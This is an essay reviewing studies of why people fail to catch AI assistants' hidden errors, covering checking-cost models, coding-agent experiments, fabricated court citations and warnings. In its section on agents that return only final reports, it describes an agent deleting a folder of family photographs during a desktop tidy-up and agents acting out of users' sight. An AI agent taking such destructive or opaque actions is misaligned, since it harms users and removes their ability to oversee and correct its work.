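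If Cox is right, checking depends on whether people *believe* errors are rare. An AI user can come to believe that from the assistant's reputation, or from an apparent error rate of 0.6% that is low because they haven't been checking.

One kind of error can also be rare even if errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Similarly, a user who has become good at catching an assistant's invented references could still miss most instances of a fault that appears once in a thousand answers.

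### When is it sensible to check less?

Checking an assistant that is nearly always right takes time and rarely finds an error. Stein worries about unchecked AI output but accepts that checking less is often efficient, because verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it. By this argument, users who accept a mostly right assistant's answers are behaving sensibly, even though some errors get through.

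Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth the time. The core of the calculation fits in one line. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error escapes, t the minutes spent checking, w the cost of a minute, and λ the speed at which checking finds errors. The user wants to make this total as small as possible:

wt + qL·e^(−λt)

The first term is the cost of checking. The second is the expected loss from errors that checking misses, which shrinks as t grows. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it costs, which gives a best checking time of

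t* = ln(qLλ/w)/λ

At that point, the share of outputs with an escaped error is

q·e^(−λt*) = w/(λL)

The result does not depend on the error rate q. Suppose we measure everything in minutes, so w is 1, an escaped error wastes 500 minutes, and λ is 0.2, so finding an error takes five minutes on average.

| Outputs that are wrong | Best checking time per output | Outputs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
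| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 1% |
| 5% | 8.0 minutes | 1% |
| 2% | 3.5 minutes | 1% |
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

So a sensible user checks less as the assistant improves. But until the error rate falls below 1%, the improvement saves time without reducing the rate of unnoticed errors. Faster checks do reduce that rate. If the assistant's sources were easier to look up and λ doubled to 0.4, the rate of unnoticed errors would fall to 0.5%.

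Lijo's version adds the time needed to repair a detected error. If checking an output takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of trouble, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

The result assumes that each output has at most one error that matters and that repairs always work. It also assumes that the user decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop at the first error they find. If they do stop there, escapes (errors left in the finished work) fall from 0.84% to 0.60% as the assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 30%, instead of staying constant. Lijo hasn't tested on people whether escapes stay level as an assistant improves.

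For silent errors, the most doubtful assumption is that enough time will find anything. A reader who doesn't know the subject can stare at a missing step all afternoon. If a share u of errors is beyond the user's ability to find, the best they can do is let through

uq + w/(λL)

If u is 40%, that is 3% of outputs when the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and 5% when it is wrong 10% of the time. In this more realistic case, a better assistant does lead to better work, because a user can't make up for its errors by checking harder.

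Lijo points out that someone other than the user often bears the loss from an error, while the calculation also treats that loss as the user's own. If a consultant bears only 50 of the 500 minutes and the client bears the rest, checking isn't worthwhile for the consultant at any error rate below 10%. Below that rate, a consultant who knows exactly how often the assistant is wrong can still rationally skip checking and pass every error on to the client.

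### What a wrong estimate costs

Even a user who bears the whole loss needs to know the error rate, q, to decide how long to check. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and the user believes the rate is 2%. They check for 3.5 minutes instead of 8.0 and let errors through in 2.5% of outputs instead of 1%. They save about 4.6 minutes per output but lose an average of 7.5 minutes to the additional errors. Because they save the time immediately and the loss comes later, they may well think they have become more efficient.

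Users lose less time by overestimating the error rate than by underestimating it. A user who overestimates it by the same factor, and believes it is 12.5%, loses 1.6 minutes per output, compared with 2.9 for the user who underestimates it. The direction of the main effect doesn't depend on the formula for detection. Lijo proves that, under the other assumptions, people who underestimate the error rate never check more than they should and never let fewer errors through, no matter how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time.

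The checking loop produces this kind of underestimate. The user who checked 5% of outputs saw an apparent error rate of 0.6%. If they believed that figure, they would conclude from the calculation that they should stop checking altogether, since it is below 1%. Errors would then get through in 5% of outputs, and the user would lose an expected 25 minutes per output, compared with 13 minutes for a user who knew the true rate and checked accordingly. So the reply that it is sensible to accept a mostly right assistant holds only for users whose estimate of its error rate doesn't come from their own neglected checks.

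An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, may show what happens when people underestimate an assistant's errors. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Those who also received an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worth the extra errors only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes.

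The consultants may have overestimated how well GPT-4 could do the task. Or they may have cared little about mistakes in an experiment, and would have checked little even if they had understood the model's limits. Lijo notes that the published data can't separate these explanations. Telling some participants the model's true error rate on the task would help separate them.

Lijo ran a test of that kind, but with an AI model as the checker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the correct values one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600. It reviewed the same 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, under different sets of instructions.

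When the instructions included the true error rate, the model looked up figures in every draft and missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 9 of the finished briefs, about three quarters of those whose drafts had one. By the values the model was using, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of loss. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the missed errors came from not looking up those lines.

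In a third version, Lijo also told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing. Lijo notes that the experiment, which involved one AI model following explicit costs, is not direct evidence about people. But it shows that a false error rate is enough to produce the pattern, without boredom, competing tasks or fatigue.

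### How many clean checks justify stopping?

A user who wants to stop checking on good grounds has to show that the error rate is low enough. Suppose they check n outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, that chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 clean checks in a row. The number is about 3 divided by the error rate the user will accept, and Lijo's threshold of 0.85% requires 352.

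Each of the 299 checks also has to be certain to catch an error if there is one. If each check finds only 60% of errors, the user needs 498 clean ones. A user who checks 5% of outputs would need nearly 6,000 outputs to complete even 299 checks. The checked outputs have to be a fair sample of the kind of work in question, and the count starts again if the developer changes the model. An assistant that deserves to pass will also often fail. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 outputs without a mistake.

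Few people who use an assistant for everyday tasks will ever do this. At lower stakes, though, the number of audits needed is manageable. In Lijo's experiment, checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, and about 67 audits that find no errors are enough to rule out a rate that high. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had written 140 briefs in which no errors were planted, and an automatic comparison with the filings found no mistakes in them. The briefs covered only 20 sets of filings, however, so they were less independent than the calculation assumes. Sonnet 5.5, which had no information about this record, checked every line of the 20 of these briefs that Lijo gave it to review and found nothing to correct.

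## Do visible failures lead people to check for hidden ones?

Users who never audit an assistant may look more closely for a while after they see something go wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an assistant's citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another said they didn't look at much of what a coding tool did unless it wasn't working.

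If visible failures reliably led people to check for hidden ones, an assistant that occasionally crashed would keep its users alert to silent errors. Researchers tested this in a programming experiment.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, a program that edits code directly instead of only suggesting changes. They could hand in their code only after it passed a set of tests they couldn't see. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

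The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The visible failures were crude, such as a function that returned an empty list, and the failed tests came with a comment that pointed out the problem. The silent defects passed the tests. A billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a timetable program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

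Two-thirds of the first versions were therefore wrong, including half of those that passed the tests. Few people would keep using an agent that made errors this often.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the timetable to 75% for the billing program. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

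In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40, they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, participants didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

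Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

### What happened after a visible failure

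Each participant did the three kinds of task in a fixed order, which differed between participants. Dissanayake and colleagues could therefore compare silent defects that came before the visible failure with those that came after it in the same round.

| Position of the silent defect | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Straight after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
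| After the visible failure and one correct task | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 if a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success can make them less alert again. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people had the correct task in between.

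I would put even less weight on it than that.

A discrepancy in the results weakens it further. The paper elsewhere puts the overall rate after a visible failure at 40%, which would be 14 of 35, but the last two rows of the table add up to 13. If the missing case belongs in the last row, the rate there doubles to 18%.

The rate in the last row is also much lower than in the first. If alertness had only worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent defects, not 9%. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after a failure could easily be chance, so the contrast comes mostly from six people doing badly rather than from twelve doing well. Perhaps a success is especially reassuring just after the user has dealt with a failure, or perhaps the six were weaker programmers.

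The first row isn't a clean baseline either. Participants did the tasks in the same order in both rounds, so all 18 had seen a visible failure before the second round began. A better experiment would show some people no visible failures, and vary how many correct tasks the others completed before they met a silent defect.

A larger group of results suggests that feedback on earlier work can help people find silent defects. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and many learned that code they had submitted was wrong. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but those checks exposed and identified more defects.

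Practice could explain some of this improvement, but people may well learn more from finding out that they missed a silent error than from seeing a crash. A crash that the tests catch can suggest that the tests are working. The results didn't noticeably lower participants' confidence, though, which averaged 4.17 on tasks with silent defects in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

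A failure might worry people more if the task looked easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of how many it had got wrong.

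Next, participants could bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at that error rate |
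|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the drop was only 6 cents, while the value in the last column falls by 20. (That column is a simple calculation from the error rates. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may reasonably have expected less success than they had watched.)

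Which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference to people's bids. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more, as measured by a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams.

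In both experiments, people responded to failures they could see. But Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay for a tool, not how carefully they checked its work, and someone can value a tool less without reading its output more closely. Their participants also saw no results from their own attempts until the end, so no run of successes could restore their trust. The experiment therefore doesn't test the finding that alertness fades after one correct task.

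### What a passed test proves

Programmers get more error signals than most users because code can crash or fail a test. But a test reveals only the errors that it happens to exercise. These three tests of the faulty billing program use invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A charge of 100 and a cancelled charge of 40 | 100 | 100 |
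| A charge of 100 and a refund of 100 | 0 | 100 |

The program passes the first two tests, and the second even looks like a careful check of an awkward case. Only a test with a refund exposes the defect.

How reassuring a pass should be depends on how many faulty programs the tests catch. If a share q of programs is faulty, the tests catch a share s of those, and correct programs always pass, then

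P(faulty | passed) = q(1 − s)/(1 − qs)

Suppose 10% of programs are faulty. If the tests catch 60% of them, about 4% of the programs that pass are still faulty. If the tests catch only 10%, the figure is about 9%, so passing the tests barely lowers the chance that a program is faulty.

One participant in the coding study assumed that a solution was correct because it had passed the tests. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, wrote a test for it and found a defect.

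### Fabricated citations in court

Many kinds of work have no equivalent of a failed test. An itinerary that sends someone to a museum on a day it is closed looks fine until they arrive. If a summary leaves out an important condition, readers may never have a reason to check it.

Legal briefs are the best-documented example, because court records are public. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of such cases, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that invented citations are hard to spot because the standard format is easy to imitate. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to look it up.

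Even after being told about one error, people don't always check for others. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports a similar case from Alabama. A lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. A New York lawyer told a court that she routinely checked her citations by hand, but according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a manual check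 would have instantly exposed any of the fabricated ones.

These cases can't show how people usually react to a first scare, because courts have no reason to write about lawyers who check every citation afterwards.

Many of the people who miss fabricated citations aren't lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Judges, their clerks and opposing lawyers do much of the sorting of real authorities from invented ones. Unlike most readers of a summary or a report, an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

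Courts can miss fabrications too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft it. In October 2026 an appeals court took the judge off the case. Peer reviewers have also missed invented references. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by two major computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

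Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* page listed 1,455 by May 2026. In the latest detailed count, the vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases on the page on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database gained roughly 750 cases in each of the last two five-month periods, so it is still growing quickly but no longer accelerating.

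The count covers only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it leaves out every fabrication that nobody caught. Charlotin notes that it also includes some decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it.

The mix of errors in the database probably also reflects which kinds are easy to catch. Of the 3,609 errors that LawDistrict examined, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up a misdescribed case shows only that it exists, so someone has to read the decision and compare it with the brief to discover the error. Misdescriptions may therefore make up a larger share of all errors than of the errors people catch.

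### How researchers check an assistant's answers

Academic researchers also depend on accurate citations. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use assistants such as ChatGPT for work they had already planned. Each participant worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. The participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about checking.

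Participants tended to check an answer when it conflicted with something they knew, made a bold claim without a reference, or didn't sound like the paper's authors. Past experience of invented references also led them to check. People who asked for a summary of a familiar paper checked parts of it, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them, even though they were least able to judge those summaries by reading them.

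Participants didn't always check further, even after noticing an error. One participant saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model, decided that it made no difference and moved on. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that such a need may never arise.

One participant's behaviour resembled the pattern in the coding study. Inaccurate quotations in the past had made her wary, so she looked up a quotation in the original paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, concluded that it was correct, and didn't check the next two quotations.

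The researchers used several methods, with mixed results:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant for sources | One participant asked three times and got fabricated references and the same two links |
| Look for the reference elsewhere | A search of Google Scholar failed to find one of the fabricated references, but some links led other participants to missing or wrong pages |
| Search the source for the claim | One participant found nothing under "mind perception theory" and then found "mind perception", but searches failed when the assistant had reworded the source |
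| Compare the answer with the request | One participant first blamed his own wording, then reread the conversation and found that the assistant had never suggested papers on the topic he wanted |
| Compare two assistants | One participant was reassured by "some common answer", although two assistants can share a mistake |

Going to the original source was the most common and most informative way to check, but it took effort and usually meant leaving the assistant. A check could also introduce a new error. One participant opened a paper that a research tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review. He believed the label and discarded the paper because he wasn't interested in reviews.

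The share of errors participants caught is unknown because nobody checked every answer independently. Thinking aloud may also have made people more careful than usual, and it rarely captures a quick decision not to check. The study is still useful because it shows how people can distrust an assistant, check some of its work and still miss errors. Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust these tools.

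### When an agent returns only the final report

The researchers could at least see each answer as it arrived, but an agent that works through many steps may show its user only the finished result.

Suppose the user with the quarterly costs asks an agent to total them, compare the total with a budget of 5,000 and suggest what to do with any money left over. If the agent gets 3,900 at the first step, it will report 1,100 to spare and perhaps recommend a new laptop. The costs actually come to 5,100, so the user has already overspent by 100. Because every later step follows correctly from the wrong total, the report will be consistent, and the user may never see the column with "1200 est." in it.

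Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 incidents, describe how agents that do more on their own can keep acting on a mistaken picture of the situation and carry the error into later actions. In 38 incidents, users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One person asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

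Wang and colleagues also divided the incidents by how much the agent did between the points where a person was involved.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The problem was visible, but too late to act | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

These counts don't show that autonomous agents make fewer hidden errors, because a deleted database is much more likely to make the news than a wrong figure in the middle of a long task. But the second row fits their account of how agents fail, in which the agent may have finished acting by the time the user sees a problem.

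Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Some of those errors will cause a crash or a failed test, and a good agent will notice and repair them. If it repairs half of all errors, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 22%. The user is better off, but the remaining errors are the silent ones, and the user no longer sees the failures that might have made them suspicious. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that "you do not think" when using coding agents, because they repeat and revise the work on their own.

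Researchers could test whether visible failures prompt people to look for hidden ones by giving two groups the same finished work, which contains silent defects. One group would see a log of the crashes and failed tests that the agent repaired along the way, and the other would see only the final report. If visible failures do prompt checking, the group with the log should find more of the defects.

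## Do expertise, warnings or a second AI help people catch errors?

Most advice about AI mistakes recommends knowing your subject, remembering that AI can be wrong, or asking another AI to check. All three can help, though less than one might expect, and a second AI may lead people to miss errors they would have caught alone.

### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject can notice when an answer conflicts with what they know, which is probably why advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners in the coding experiment. But they have to compare what they read with what they know, which readers of the Moses question failed to do, and then trust their own knowledge over the machine. Scientific American describes simulations of drone warfare in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot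 then agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. Participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with.

### Knowing about AI

Someone who understands language models knows that they invent things, but can't tell from that whether a particular total is wrong. According to Scientific American, a writer acknowledged in May 2026 that their book on how AI is shaping public discourse contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotes produced by AI.

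*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the work they do with an AI assistant. In the study, 246 American adults each attempted 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for US law schools. They had to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) at least once per problem, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

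The participants got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so about a third of its answers were wrong. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems.

| Score out of 20 | Participants | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 |
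| 16 | 22 | 17.7 |

Nobody scored above 16. If unaided scores are roughly bell-shaped, about six people in a group this size would have done so without help. Most participants seem to have submitted ChatGPT's answers, including those to a few problems it regularly got wrong.

They may have misjudged the assistant more than themselves. Afterwards they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, four more than it did. Anyone who believes that, and takes most of their answers from ChatGPT, will naturally expect a score of about 17. (They also thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, two more than the unaided sample averaged, so some of this is ordinary overconfidence.)

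Their confidence in individual answers was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no reliable link with overestimation. Since these were self-ratings made after the problems, the correlation might only mean that people who rate their technical knowledge highly also rate their scores highly.

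AI literacy didn't seem to help. It had no reliable link with people's scores or with how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI tools well.

A second experiment found the same pattern. It paid 452 people for judging their own performance accurately and had its own group without AI. But people don't overestimate themselves on every task that involves AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI but no other support. The size of the underestimate didn't differ reliably between groups.

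Attitudes to AI may matter more than knowledge of it. In an image-classification experiment reported by Scientific American, participants received guidance that was right only half the time. When they believed the guidance came from AI, those who viewed AI more favourably did worse, but attitudes to AI made no difference when they believed it came from people.

### Can relying on AI weaken the knowledge that catches errors?

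If subject knowledge is the best protection, it matters whether people keep it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks to test whether a chatbot would teach them to recognise false news. Participants judged pairs of headlines and images, some real and some AI-generated, and discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and argued against any wrong judgment. They then judged new pairs alone.

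The chatbot gave good advice. Before the study, the researchers tested it on 55 items and removed the six that it misclassified.

People were 21% more accurate on average while they had the chatbot. Their unaided accuracy after the chats was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* gives the fall as 15 percentage points and reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving. One said the chatbots had stressed checking several sources but "didn't teach me much about exploring the context of the images themselves".

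This is weaker evidence of a lost skill than it sounds. Participants also judged some items alone *before* talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those didn't change significantly over the month, though it should have fallen too if they had lost the skill. Perhaps people made less effort just after the chatbot had done the work for them. Each unaided test after a chat also counted only four new items per person, and the study compared the same people at different times, so tiredness or harder items could explain part of the fall.

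People tended to do better at unaided detection later when the chatbot had asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer. This is a correlation within the study, and the questions could slow people down at first.

### Do warnings make people check?

Chi B. Vu and colleagues at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for both kinds of task. According to Scientific American, the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the maths, which few did.

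Some students said they already trusted AI with maths. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had added to imitate a real deadline. So the students were aware of the warning, but other considerations outweighed it, at least on one task. The reported results cover only how often students checked, not how many errors they caught.

Telling people to check for errors can fail too. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes a chemistry course that explicitly told students to verify and correct their bibliographies. Many spent more than an hour doing so, but in 49% of student reports, fabricated references still appeared in the final essays.

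*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that shows another way a warning can go wrong. In the experiment, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school were given eight maths puzzles meant for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT answer, and half the answers were wrong. One group first read a short introduction to ChatGPT. The other also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, which took about three and a half minutes longer.

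| Text | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Introduction, limits and advice | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The fall in the first column could easily be chance, but the rise in the second was statistically significant. If we treat each group as one observer, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.7 with the short text and 0.4 with the long one, while the criterion (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.15. With so few students, the apparent loss of sensitivity may not be real. Students given the long text rejected more answers of both kinds, which fits the change in criterion.

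That is a poor tradeoff when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and these rates still hold. Out of 100 answers, the longer text would lead the user to accept about 0.4 fewer wrong answers and reject about 17 more correct ones.

Rejecting a wrong answer didn't often lead students to the right one, either. In 47 of the 69 cases where they rejected ChatGPT's wrong suggestion, they chose another wrong option, about as often as they would have by guessing.

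Other warnings have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text significantly reduced overreliance, and another by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's text warned people that the model did worse on data unlike its training data, which gave them a reason to distrust some answers more than others.

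### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to teach users which questions a model tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. People who learned the model's weaknesses didn't answer more questions correctly with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

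Perhaps there was nothing to teach, because the model's errors were scattered across too many kinds of question. The researchers measured this with two quantities for each group of similar questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A pattern is worth learning if the model often fails on it and it accounts for a large share of the model's errors. The researchers looked for topics where the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems, five of the 49 topics met that threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid that topic would still face almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors. If this difference is typical, teaching users such patterns gets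 harder as models improve.

Poor descriptions of the patterns are a more likely reason for the 2023 result. Mozannar and colleagues had generated the descriptions automatically. When Stringham and colleagues tested that method on patterns they already knew, its descriptions never averaged above 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, often scored close to 4.

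They also questioned the measure of success, because someone may know that the model is bad at a kind of question and still use its answer for lack of a better one. They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Participants then learned the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

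Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail. The results by subject were much less even:

| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects in which people improved were explicitly mentioned in the lessons. Where they got worse, they seem to have applied a lesson to questions it didn't fit. For example, a user who has learned that a model is good at "reasoning about people" might wrongly trust it on a moral dilemma.

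The experiment had no group that judged the questions twice without any teaching, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. It also tested whether people could tell when to avoid the model, not whether they could find a mistake in an answer they already had. Knowing when to avoid the model is useful, but Stringham and colleagues note that some people are then left with a question they can't answer by themselves, as Puppart and Aru's students were.

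### A second AI to help people judge

A second AI can check answers on any subject without getting tired. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI help makes people better at checking answers like these. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Others were factual or reasoning questions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI often gets wrong.

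One group worked alone. A second saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. A third worked with Google's Gemini, which broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about for the person to edit. For each item, the researchers used the most common of three people's answers.

The people who worked alone got 62.5% of the items right. With Sonnet's suggestions the figure was 61.7%, and with Gemini's it was 64.5%, so the help seemed to make little difference. But the average hides a large change:

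overall accuracy = P(model right) × P(person right | model right) + P(model wrong) × P(person right | model wrong)

On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy on the items each model got right rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively. There were nearly twice as many of those items, so the gains roughly made up for the losses. This table works out the totals from the published percentages:

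| Out of 100 items | Person right, model also right | Person right, model wrong | Person right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet, no help | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 54.6 | 7.1 | 61.7 |
| Compared with Gemini, no help | 49.3 | 13.2 | 62.5 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 56.5 | 8.0 | 64.5 |

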